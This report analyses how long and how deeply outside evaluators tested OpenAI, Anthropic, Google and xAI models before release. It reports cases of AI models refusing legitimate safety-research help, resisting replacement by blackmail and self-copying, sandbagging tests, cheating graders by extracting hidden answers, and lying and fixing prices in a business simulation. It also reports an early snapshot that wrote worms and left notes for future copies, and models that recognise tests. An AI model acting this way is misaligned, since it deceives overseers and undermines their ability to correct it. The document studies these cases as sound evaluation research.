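| Dates and unit | Work "spanned 3 weeks"; interim report 1 August; release 7 August. **Gap:** no first day of access in the card | Every main step dated, 4 to 14 November; release 19 November |
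| Active testing time | 3 weeks. **Gap:** no person-hours | Two weeks, main results from 12 November on. **Gap:** no person-hours |
| Checkpoint tested | gpt-5-thinking. **Gap:** snapshot not identified in the card | Two checkpoints, dated by delivery. **Gap:** nature of the bug and its repair |
| Depth of access | Model, reasoning in some tests, background information, checklist answers | Model, visible reasoning, checklist answers, some benchmark scores |
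| Limited or refused | Reasoning available in only some tests. **Gap:** no list of refused requests | No zero data retention for visible reasoning. **Gap:** no list of refused requests |
| Lead time | 6 calendar days from the interim report | 5 calendar days from the preliminary report |
| Who could edit | OpenAI reviewed the report; METR listed what it redacted | OpenAI had to approve the report and could have blocked some conclusions |

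The GPT-5 entry is much more complete than those for o1-preview, GPT-4.5 and o3. It still lacks a start date, a snapshot label and an estimate of staff hours, which would fit on one line and would not help a competitor or an attacker.

Sato listed three things METR had redacted from its GPT-5 report: details and exact wording of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context around the interim report of 1 August. He said none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. The list is useful because readers can see what kind of material is missing. It also shows that OpenAI's card, which prints only summaries of the checklist answers, omits the wording a careful reader would most want to check them against.

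METR's Codex-Max report discloses limits on METR's independence. METR and OpenAI informally understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions during the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

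OpenAI's published sample contract terms treat a model's outputs as confidential until the company releases that version to the public, and they expressly include snapshots. Outputs from an early checkpoint that OpenAI never releases would therefore stay confidential after the launch. If METR's agreement has the same terms, METR could publish new tests of the released Codex-Max without approval, but would need approval to publish anything it had learned from the 4 November checkpoint.

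## Claude models from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6: early snapshots, short notice and an assessment not given

METR lost several days of its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to a faulty checkpoint. Apollo Research had already had a worse problem of this kind with Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025. Apollo tested an early snapshot and found it so deceptive that they advised against deploying it, even inside Anthropic. Anthropic published this advice in its system card, and Fortune (2025) reported it two days after the release.

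### Opus 4: a warning about an early snapshot

Apollo looks for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer's intentions. Most of its tests gave the snapshot a goal in the system prompt and told it to pursue that goal "at any cost". According to the summary Anthropic published, Apollo found more strategic deception in the snapshot than in any other frontier model it had studied. The snapshot fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms. When Apollo later asked the snapshot about its actions, it sometimes kept up the deception. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the snapshot was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

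The snapshot obeyed harmful system prompts far too readily, which Anthropic thinks explains Apollo's findings "largely but not entirely". In one of its own tests, Anthropic gave an early snapshot a system prompt saying it was a shopping assistant for the dark web, and the snapshot searched for weapons-grade nuclear material. A model this obedient will appear to scheme in tests that instruct it to pursue a goal by any means.

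While investigating, Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out of training the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset and made several other changes, because it did not think the omission was the sole cause. One of its tests used system prompts for applications that would deceive and harm their users, such as a medical advice app selling sham products. Early snapshots complied almost every time, while the released model complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

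When Anthropic released the model, it had no results from Apollo's tests for the final version and only its own tests to show that the model no longer behaved this way. It inferred from similar scenarios in its automated audit that the released version behaved roughly like other models on the market. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, one critic finds it strange that Anthropic hired Apollo, received such a warning and then didn't hire it again for the final version, but considers companies that admit no such risks far worse. Apollo may have returned to the model later, since Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report*, a study of sabotage risk from Opus 4, has an appendix titled "Apollo Research Evaluation".

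Those tests gave mixed results. In one scenario, the released model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs, even when the replacement was more capable and shared its values, though Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave it no other way to survive. If the model believed it had already started copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it generally continued. Anthropic added training against this second behaviour only "very late", so the released model still largely showed it. Like outsiders, a company's own staff can evidently find a problem too late to fix it.

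An obvious fault can also hide subtler ones. In ordinary security audits, testers who find many serious problems spend their time documenting them and have little left to look for subtler ones. They may also blame the known fault for behaviour that had another cause. If the snapshot Apollo tested had a subtler tendency to deceive, its readiness to obey any system prompt could have masked it, and only a second test after that fault was fixed would have revealed it.

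Anthropic offers a partial answer, arguing that if the model often made subtle attempts at self-preservation, dozens of hours of human review across dozens of test variants should have turned up at least some moderately subtle ones. Reviewers saw only blatant attempts. This inference about self-preservation is reasonable, but it relies on Anthropic's own methods, and Anthropic had hired Apollo to reduce the risk that those methods would miss something.

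Testing an early snapshot's behaviour can make the released model look worse than it is, because the developer may have fixed the problem before release. The more common worry is that an early snapshot understates the released model's ability. Apollo's warning gave Anthropic a reason to fix the model, but customers could learn little from it about the version they could use.

### Sonnet 4.5: five working days and a model that noticed the tests

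Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Monday 29 September 2025. UK AISI had received access the previous Monday, 22 September, which gave it seven calendar days, or five working days, to test the model and write its summary. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* says that UK AISI and Apollo sent their initial findings "on fairly short notice". Charnock and colleagues, citing Anthropic, write that both organisations had less than a week, but Anthropic's passage on outside testing gives an access date only for UK AISI.

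It is also unclear how late in development the tested versions were. Anthropic calls them "late pre-deployment snapshots", while both evaluators' summaries refer to "an early snapshot", in brackets that mark an edit. A date for each snapshot would have resolved this. Anthropic did compare the shared snapshots with the released model, which it had not done for Opus 4, and found no significant differences in the behaviours the evaluators had studied.

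UK AISI tested how the model behaves when it discovers or is told that it will be replaced. The snapshot acted to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Claude Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Claude Opus 4.1. UK AISI based these tests partly on an unreleased Anthropic auditing tool and one of the company's published scenarios. Using a developer's tools saves a lot of time in a five-day window, but any weakness in them affects the external evaluator's results as well as the developer's.

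Apollo found strategic deception in 0% of runs, compared with up to 12% on some tasks for other models. The snapshot still schemed in rare cases when strongly prompted towards a goal that rewarded scheming. It also deliberately did worse on a test when it found hints that a high score would lead Anthropic to remove the ability it had shown.

Both evaluators were cautious about their good results because the model often noticed that it was in a test. In UK AISI's scenarios, it mentioned this unprompted 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. Apollo found unambiguous references to being tested in 58% of cases, up from 22% for Opus 4.1. In at least some of Apollo's tests, the model was more likely to behave honestly when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test. Apollo therefore could not rule out that this suspicion partly explained the low rate of deception.

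In a hypothetical example, a model deceives nobody in 1,000 runs, so its true rate of deception is probably below 0.3%. If it recognised the test in 580 of those runs, only the other 420 are evidence of how it behaves outside tests, and the limit rises to about 0.7%. The higher limit still assumes that the model did not suspect a test in the runs where it didn't mention one. More runs of the same tests would lower both limits but would not make this assumption any safer.

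Anthropic could go further because it had access to the model's internals. Its researchers found internal patterns associated with recognising a test. These patterns had grown stronger during training and made good behaviour more likely. When the researchers suppressed them and repeated the tests, the worst rates of misbehaviour were still lower than those of earlier models. The best evidence that the improvement was real came from the developer. The passages on UK AISI and Apollo mention no access to the model's internals.

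### Opus 4.5: eight days, probably calendar days

For Claude Opus 4.5, released on Monday 24 November 2025, Anthropic printed a summary in which UK AISI gives both a start date and a duration. Its testing began on 13 November and "lasted 8 days". UK AISI doesn't specify the type of day, but the calendar nearly settles it:

| If the 8 days are | Last day of testing | Working days | Time left before the release |
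|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar days | Thursday 20 November | 6 | One full working day and a weekend |
| Working days | Monday 24 November | 8 | None |

The days were much more likely to be calendar days than working days. If they were working days, UK AISI would have finished on the day Anthropic published the findings, leaving no time to write or review them. Counting calendar days, UK AISI would have had six working days, less than a third of the European benchmark of 20.

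The institute used this time to test whether the model would sabotage safety research when it worked as an assistant inside an AI company. It found no sabotage, although the model often refused to help with safety research that it considered inappropriate. The test environment was more realistic than before, and on harmless tasks models struggled to distinguish it from records of real programming work. The model made unprompted remarks about being tested about half as often as Sonnet 4.5 did (12.7% compared with 26.5% in runs without reasoning). But when UK AISI asked it directly whether it was looking at a test or at real use, it was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling them apart.

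UK AISI called its results "initial evidence" and noted that it had tried only a limited set of scenarios. It applied the same methods to Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that testing for misbehaviour is harder than testing ability because evaluators have to establish whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, as well as whether it could. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods at length, but it came out in April 2026, five months after the release, so readers of the system card had only the short summary.

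CAISI tested the same model's knowledge of biology in "a one-week window, which included at least 2–3 days of red-teaming". Few developers give both the length of a window and the time an evaluator spent working in it. But Anthropic's passage on this work includes no findings, so readers don't learn whether CAISI found the accurate protocols and new ideas for biological threats it was looking for.

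The early-snapshot problem also affected Anthropic's own biology tests. Anthropic ran the slower tests (red-teaming and trials with human participants) on a helpful-only version made from an earlier snapshot. It then compared scores on automated tests and concluded that the earlier snapshot performed as well as the released model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend this check.

One of those trials also shows how much a few extra days can change a score. Experts had to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, some with the model's help and some with only the internet. In the Opus 4 trial they had two days, and in the Opus 4.5 trial they had four. Dividing the average scores of the assisted groups by the reported improvement gives the scores of the unassisted ones:

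| Trial | Time | Average score with the model | Improvement over the internet alone | Implied score without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.498 | 1.82 times | 0.27 |
| Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.668 | 1.97 times | 0.34 |

People without the model scored about a quarter higher in the longer trial, which Anthropic attributes to the extra time. A reader who compared only the scores of 0.498 and 0.668 would credit the whole increase to the newer model. The 1.97-fold improvement was just below the twofold level that Anthropic had set in advance as an important signal, so readers need to know how long the trial lasted.

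### Opus 4.6: three working days and no assessment

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on Thursday 5 February 2026. According to the summary in Anthropic's card, UK AISI tested an early snapshot "over 3 working days". The unit of time is now clear, but the summary doesn't give the dates. UK AISI later confirmed that its conclusions also seemed to hold for the final model.

Three days produced a good deal, probably because UK AISI already had its scenarios and tools from the previous model. It again found no sabotage of safety research. The model refused to help with safety research in 26% of interactions, down from 60% for Opus 4.5. UK AISI also measured how well the model recognised tests:

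| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being tested without a prompt | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the test from a pair of conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single conversation as a test when asked | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested much less often than its predecessors did, yet was much better at recognising a test when asked. Its failure to mention a test is therefore weaker evidence that it believed a scenario was real. UK AISI warned that the model might behave differently in tests, or might commit sabotage so rarely that the test scenarios missed it.

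Apollo received an early checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and a second on Monday 26 January. There were eight working days from that Monday through the day before the release, but Anthropic does not say which day Apollo's access or testing ended. miclchen reports that Apollo has indicated its testing window was shorter than those dates suggest.

In a statement that it co-wrote with Anthropic and endorsed, Apollo explains why it gave no formal assessment. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no "egregious misalignment", but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time, so it declined. According to the statement, readers should not count the testing as evidence for or against the model.

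Apollo judged that its existing tests could no longer distinguish a well-behaved model from one that behaved well because it recognised the tests. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model passes the tests 95% of the time. If a misaligned model recognises the tests and passes 90% of the time, a pass lowers the probability of misalignment only to about 9.5%. If a misaligned model passed only 30% of the time, a pass would lower it to about 3%. Apollo needed time to build a test closer to the second kind, not just to finish running its existing ones.

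UK AISI's figures suggest this might have been possible. It found remarks about being tested in only 2.3% of interactions with its snapshot, while Apollo reported high levels of such remarks. The two groups may have had different snapshots or counted differently, but UK AISI had also spent months making its scenarios resemble real work. The difference suggests that how often a model mentions being tested depends heavily on the test.

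More testing days might not have been enough without deeper access to the model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed the model's remarks about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. Evaluators with black-box access can't run this experiment. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have access to the model's internal activity and, where a company can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, to an equivalent tool. Anthropic had such a tool for Opus 4.6 and found somewhat more misbehaviour when using it. Apollo stands to benefit from wider access, but its argument follows from the experiment. It later worked inside OpenAI as an embedded evaluator.

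Andon Labs, another outside tester, found troubling behaviour in Opus 4.6 while measuring how well it could run a simulated vending-machine business. The model fixed prices with its competitors, lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it then decided not to send. The system prompt had told it to do what it takes to maximise profits, so these results are weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. But they show that a long task with a believable purpose can bring out conduct that a direct test of alignment may miss. Anthropic does not report how long Andon Labs had access to the model.

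### Why the missing assessment is worth publishing

If Anthropic had left Apollo out of the Opus 4.6 card, readers would have had to guess whether Anthropic had asked Apollo to test the model, whether Apollo had been too busy, or whether Apollo had found something Anthropic preferred not to publish. Readers of the Opus 4.5 card face that uncertainty, because it has a section on UK AISI's alignment tests but none on Apollo. If Anthropic had written only that Apollo had tested Opus 4.6 and found no egregious misalignment, the statement would have been accurate, and most readers would have taken it as reassurance.

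The published statement prevents that mistake. It also lets other evaluators know that a respected set of tests had stopped working on this model, so they should check their own. The statement has its own section in the card and begins by saying that the work was inconclusive, so *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* is unfair to complain that Anthropic buried the episode as "a procedural footnote". Its objection that the episode was treated as a non-event is stronger, because Anthropic released the model ten days after Apollo received the second checkpoint, which was too soon for the experiments Apollo had in mind. In his review, *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi argues that the release was correct but that the process behind it is breaking down and cannot be relied on for later models.

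Anthropic's own staff were short of time too. They used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems "under time pressure". A misaligned model could have used that role to distort the tests. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6 because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but the model had helped repair some of the tests behind that finding. Anthropic warns that teams on compressed timelines may accept code changes they don't fully understand. It published its report on the model's sabotage risk on 10 February, five days after releasing the model.

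### The seven disclosure items and the lack of a minimum

The table covers what Anthropic published about Apollo's, UK AISI's and CAISI's work in the passages discussed here:

| Item | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and unit of time | None for Apollo | UK AISI from 22 September; none for Apollo | UK AISI from 13 November for 8 days, type not given; CAISI one week | UK AISI 3 working days, no dates; Apollo from 24 January, no end date |
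| Active testing time | Not given | Not given | UK AISI 8 days; CAISI at least 2–3 days | UK AISI 3 working days; Apollo not given |
| Checkpoint tested | Early snapshot with a known fault | Snapshots similar to the release | Early snapshot, with differences described | Early snapshots; UK AISI's findings later confirmed for the release |
| Depth of access | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
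| Limited or refused | Not given | "Fairly short notice" | Not given | No refusals listed; Apollo declined to assess |
| Lead time | Not given | Less than 7 calendar days | Probably about 4 calendar days for UK AISI | Not given |
| Who could edit | Summary in Apollo's words; editing rights not given | Summaries in the evaluators' words; editing rights not given | Summary in UK AISI's words; editing rights not given | Apollo co-wrote and endorsed its statement |

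For CAISI's work on Opus 4.6, miclchen quotes another "one-week window".

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these figures, most of which are unflattering. OpenAI's GPT-5 card gave no duration for either UK AISI or Apollo, so readers can't tell whether its testers had more time or less. Ranking developers by their published windows would therefore put those that publish at a disadvantage. But publishing the figures does not make the test evidence any stronger. UK AISI's time went from five working days to probably six and then to three, while the models became better at recognising tests and so needed more elaborate ones.

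Anthropic's descriptions of its release process for Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 mention outside assessments as one source of evidence but give no minimum time for them. The process follows the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for testing and safeguards. In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic says the policy involves "safety testing by internal teams and external partners", but doesn't give a number of days. The nearest thing to a minimum is the 20 business days that the European Code of Practice gives as an example.

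## Google's Gemini models: what is reported about outside testers' time

Google has been vaguer than OpenAI or Anthropic about how much time its outside testers had. According to its technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro, as quoted by miclchen, outside groups had black-box access to a February 2024 checkpoint "for a number of weeks".

This wording covers one of the seven disclosure items, depth of access, and nearly covers another by dating the checkpoint to within a month. It gives a unit but no number for the length of the access window. Under the invented figures used earlier, two weeks of access would allow four rounds of testing and eight weeks would allow 19. The wording omits active testing time, limits or refusals, lead time, and editing rights.

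### Gemini 2.5 Pro: tested before which release?

Google used the same phrase a year later for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This time critics also wanted to know whether outsiders had tested the model before the public could use it.

Google released the model on 25 March 2025 under the label "experimental". Within days it had offered the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people according to TIME, but it had published no safety report. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) quotes a spokesperson who said on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release, and who listed only the company's own evaluations. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, supplies several of the dates below:

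| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since first public access |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Anyone can use the "experimental" version | 0 |
| 16 April | First model card, with no mention of outside testing | 22 |
| 28 April | Updated card mentions external testers but doesn't name them | 34 |
| 6 May | Google releases Preview 05-06, the version outside groups had for "a number of weeks" | 42 |
| 17 June | General availability of the final version | 84 |
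| 29 August | Parliamentarians publish a letter of complaint | 157 |

Sixty British parliamentarians signed the August letter, PauseAI UK's *Dear Sir Demis* (2025), to Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, which builds Gemini. They accused the company of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Companies that signed the commitments promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models' risks. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that the parliamentarians demanded that Google count a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a set schedule, name its outside testers, and give the exact dates of their work.

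Google replied in a statement to Fortune and TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It also told TIME that UK AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the release on 25 March, and that the other testers included Apollo Research and the companies Dreadnode and Vaultis. Nolan's article in Fortune includes the statement but not the timing, so readers could easily assume that UK AISI had tested the model before its release.

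The statement was still accurate, because Google described the checks as part of its development process and kept developing the model until June. If UK AISI had received access on 1 May (an invented date), that would have been 37 days after the public could first use the model and 47 days before general availability. Google could then truthfully write that the institute had tested the model before its full release, though a critic could correctly object that the test came more than a month too late.

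The same ambiguity affects the other testers. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the outside groups used Preview 05-06 on AI Studio, Google's website for developers. They could turn off the safety filters, "in line with what is available on AI Studio". Unless they received this version before 6 May, they had much the same access as any developer. Some outsiders must have tested an earlier version, because the card of 28 April already mentions them.

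Google was more precise in its answers to the Future of Life Institute, where it said that the longest continuous access it gave outside testers before deployment was more than three weeks and at most five. This would fit into the six weeks between Preview 05-06 and general availability, in which case the "pre-deployment" testing began six weeks after the public first had the model. The range is too wide to compare with the European benchmark of 20 business days, since it runs from just over 15 business days to 25. Google added that it capped testers' queries, but at a higher limit than its customers had.

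The technical report does disclose that some groups worked on the tests full-time and others part-time, so "a number of weeks" stands for very different amounts of work. Google also states that the outside groups did not test the final version. This matters most for hacking, because the model had passed an early-warning threshold in Google's own tests, and the company thought that revisions in the next few months might reach the level it considers dangerous. Google's staff tested versions up to the final one and concluded that it stayed below that level, but the outside groups had no chance to check that conclusion.

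### Why the report came late

Google attributed the delay to the release stage of its models. Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, said in April that the company had already run safety tests but would publish a model card only when the model left its experimental stage. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) similarly states that the longer technical report would appear only once the 2.5 series was generally available.

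In Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*, the AI governance expert Kevin Bankston suggested that the first model card was thin either because Google had released the model before it finished testing, or because it had finished and was holding back the results until the full release. Both explanations now look partly right, since Google had a policy of publishing late and at least one important outside test had not begun when the public got the model.

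In July, the British minister Feryal Clark gave a guarded answer to a parliamentary question about Google's compliance. She said that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements and that UK AISI was in discussions with all major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025).

### Gemini 3 Pro: more findings, less about time

Google published safety results with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) has no passage on outside organisations. It describes red teaming by "specialist teams who sit outside of the model development team", but this description fits Google's own staff.

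The outside tests appear in a separate document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). It attributes them to "third party evaluator(s)", so readers can't tell whether a finding came from one group or several. thezvi objected to the missing names, partly because named testers could confirm the basic facts Google reports. Google mentioned early access for UK AISI and assessments by Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode in its launch announcement, but the safety report doesn't connect any of them to a finding.

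The findings are more useful than before. Google gives an outside result for each area of risk and states that these results informed its decision about whether the model had reached a dangerous level. It also reports that one automated test, on extremism and harms to democracy, used about 75,000 prompts, which is more informative than the test's length in days would be.

On time and access, however, Google went backwards. The phrase "a number of weeks" is gone, and so is the description of access as black-box:

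| Item | Gemini 1.5 Pro (the sentence quoted above) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (technical report, survey and TIME) | Gemini 3 Pro (safety report) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates and unit of time | "A number of weeks" | "A number of weeks"; more than 3 and up to 5 in the survey | Not given |
| Active testing time | Not given | Some groups full-time, others part-time; no hours | Not given |
| Checkpoint tested | From February 2024 | Preview 05-06; final version not tested | "Similar earlier version", no label |
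| Depth of access | Black-box | Black-box, with filters that testers could turn off | Not given |
| Limited or refused | Not given | Query limits | Not given |
| Lead time | Not given | Not given; UK AISI had the model only after its first release | Findings informed the risk decision; no dates |
| Who could edit | Not given | Testers wrote their own reports; Google rated the severity of the outputs | Google reviewed the findings; editing rights not given |

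Google addressed the checkpoint problem by running its own tests, in which it found no "material capability change" between the version the outside testers had and the final one. This supports the outside findings about the model's abilities, such as its performance on hacking tasks, more strongly than those about its behavior. The evaluators saw "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances", and training can change such a tendency without changing the model's abilities, as happened when Anthropic repaired Claude Opus 4 that spring. Customers therefore can't tell from capability scores whether the released Gemini 3 Pro deceives more or less than the tested version. Google's argument that the deception was very unlikely to cause severe harm applies better to the released model, because it rests on the model's poor abilities at stealth and at understanding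 its own situation.

### Gemini 4 Argon and its staged release

Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* on 30 September 2026 that Google was releasing its next generation in stages, first offering Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Google published its post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), on 13 October.

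Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a general section titled "Independent External Safety Testing" and sections with the same title on weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. A separate section covers work with other third parties. This separation is helpful because an outside company can help build a test without independently evaluating the model. Google used a third party in this way to develop the hacking challenges for Gemini 3 Pro.

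A staged release makes lead time harder to state. If, hypothetically, test results reached Google on 7 October, they would come a week after the first partners got access but before others did. Google would have to say which group's access date it used to measure lead time.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company's general policy, provides for involving external parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves Google a good deal of freedom over outside testing. Google has less freedom under the European Code of Practice, which it has signed.

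### A shorter account from xAI

xAI's statements give readers less to work with than Google's. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company writes that it gave third-party evaluators "an early snapshot" to test its refusal policy. The sentence has no names and no duration. An early snapshot is a poor guide to how the released model refuses, although xAI reports results for the final version unless it states otherwise.

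xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) likewise relies on "third-party testing" for its conclusion that the model's hacking ability was below that of a human professional. xAI evidently keeps records of outside access, since it answered the Future of Life Institute's questions about Grok 4. It said, for instance, that the outside tests ended before broad use of the model inside the company. OpenAI gave the opposite answer for GPT-5, whose outside tests ended after broad internal use had begun.

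### Which reasons for secrecy outlast the release

Developers and evaluators have good reasons to keep quiet while a test is under way. Thieves who learn which organisation has an unreleased model know where to attack, and rivals who learn that testing has begun can guess that a launch is near. METR restricts information about unreleased models, including evaluation timelines and the developer's name, to the researchers directly involved, who refer to each model by an animal codename. It also warns staff against confirming that they don't have access to a model, because outsiders could work out from such denials which models they do have.

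Most of this danger ends with the release, when anyone can use the model and the launch date is public. An evaluator that tested one model will probably get access to the next, so publishing the evaluator's name may still help an attacker. That is a reason to withhold some names, but not a good one for withholding the number of testing days. The concern about names hardly applies to METR, Apollo or UK AISI, whose work with developers is well known. METR published a day-by-day log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max after the model was released.

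Evaluators stay silent because of their contracts, but developers have less of an excuse. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its contracts require approval before publication to protect confidential information. A developer can give that approval or publish the dates itself, unless it has promised the evaluator confidentiality in return.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions out of training data, so the questions have to stay secret long after the model's release. In a pilot that Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August, the evaluator can't see Gemini's weights during the test, and Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. Keeping the weights and prompts secret doesn't require hiding when the test took place. If an evaluator wants to remain anonymous, perhaps because it works on weapons for a government, the report could list it as "a government body, ten working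 days".

After release, commercial secrecy is a slightly stronger reason to withhold details, since exact dates can show rivals how quickly a company turns a checkpoint into a product. The Seoul commitments make an exception for sensitive commercial information when the harm of revealing it would outweigh the benefit to society. But a company can avoid the problem by publishing durations without dates. A statement such as "Fifteen working days with a version from late in training, results five working days before release" would tell competitors very little.

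A company may also worry that disclosing a short access window will look bad beside rivals that publish nothing. The release does nothing to remove this worry, which may be the main reason some figures stay private. Requiring every developer to report the same facts would largely remove it.

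## Outside tests of GPT and Claude models, April to November 2026

In 2026, several outside evaluators published their own accounts of testing unreleased models. SecureBio's account of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 includes the first and last day of access, which Google's reports omit.

### GPT-5.5: eight days in April

SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. Counting both end dates, that is eight calendar days or six working days, and it included the Easter weekend.

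Much of the work was automated. SecureBio ran the newer checkpoint at least ten times through a test of 322 questions about solving practical problems in a virology laboratory. The model scored 52.0%, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested or any human expert who had taken the test. The margin of error was 0.3 percentage points, so extra days of testing would hardly have changed the score.

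SecureBio also had three experts with doctorates question the checkpoints by hand for about 22 hours in total, or little more than an hour each per working day. They found that the model usually steered dangerous requests toward safer topics, but that giving a harmless-sounding reason for a request could weaken its refusals. They did not systematically try to jailbreak it, so SecureBio was unsure whether a determined user could get past the safeguards.

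OpenAI had switched off the filter that screens requests for biological content, but the model could still refuse. In part of a test that involved redesigning proteins with specialised software, it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining answers. A helpful-only version, like the one SecureBio had received for GPT-5, would probably have helped more than another week of access.

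The refusals were also hard to score. On a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, the model fully or partly refused 23% of the time, but it typically still submitted a partly correct answer. SecureBio also could not fairly compare the model's refusals with those of GPT-5.4, because it had tested GPT-5.4 with the filter on and this model with the filter off. An evaluator needs access to more than one set-up to measure both a model's ability and its protection in actual use.

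### Claude Mythos 5: a shortage of hard tasks

Anthropic releases its strongest models as Fable, for general use, and as Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards, for vetted customers. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 and published a summary on 9 June, but did not disclose how many days the testing lasted or which checkpoint it tested.

METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper bound on the model's abilities quickly, but did not find one. METR had identified at least seven tasks that GPT-5 failed on every attempt. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, and METR said it would have to develop more hard tasks to find a bound through testing alone.

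METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. The results also fitted the existing trend, as did a small amount of information from Anthropic. But this is weaker evidence than a set of tasks that the model clearly can't do.

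METR says a more confident assessment would require more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer. A longer access window provides only more time. METR can write new tasks before it receives a model, so its shortage of tasks depends more on its staff than on the developer's schedule.

Anthropic had the same problem. Recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of its automated tests of AI research, so Anthropic did not run those tests on the next model, Mythos 5.1. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

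### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or more than 270

METR's next published test, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, produced a measurement that meant little despite good access. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without safeguards), the model's raw chain of thought, and a guide to setting up Codex, its own agent software. The guide was sensible because METR's attempt to use Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had produced an implausibly short time horizon. METR does not say how many days it had.

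METR began its usual measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested using the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to leak information about the hidden tests that would grade it.

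The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR counted these runs:

| Cheating runs count as | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (METR discards them) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond the range METR considers reliable |

At 2,000 working hours a year, the top of the middle interval is a task that would take one person more than five years.

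An invented example shows why the counting rule has such a large effect. A model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 40 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. If the evaluator counts the four as failures, the model's success rate is 30% and its time horizon is below 40 hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 40 hours. If the evaluator discards them, the model has solved three of six, or 50%, and its horizon is exactly 40 hours.

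A thousand more attempts with the same mix of outcomes would give the same three success rates with more precision, but wouldn't help the evaluator choose between them. A cheating run shows that the model found a loophole, but doesn't show whether it could have done the task properly. Discarding such runs can also bias the result, because a model may cheat mainly on the tasks it finds hardest. In METR's case, discarding them also left no data for several informative long tasks.

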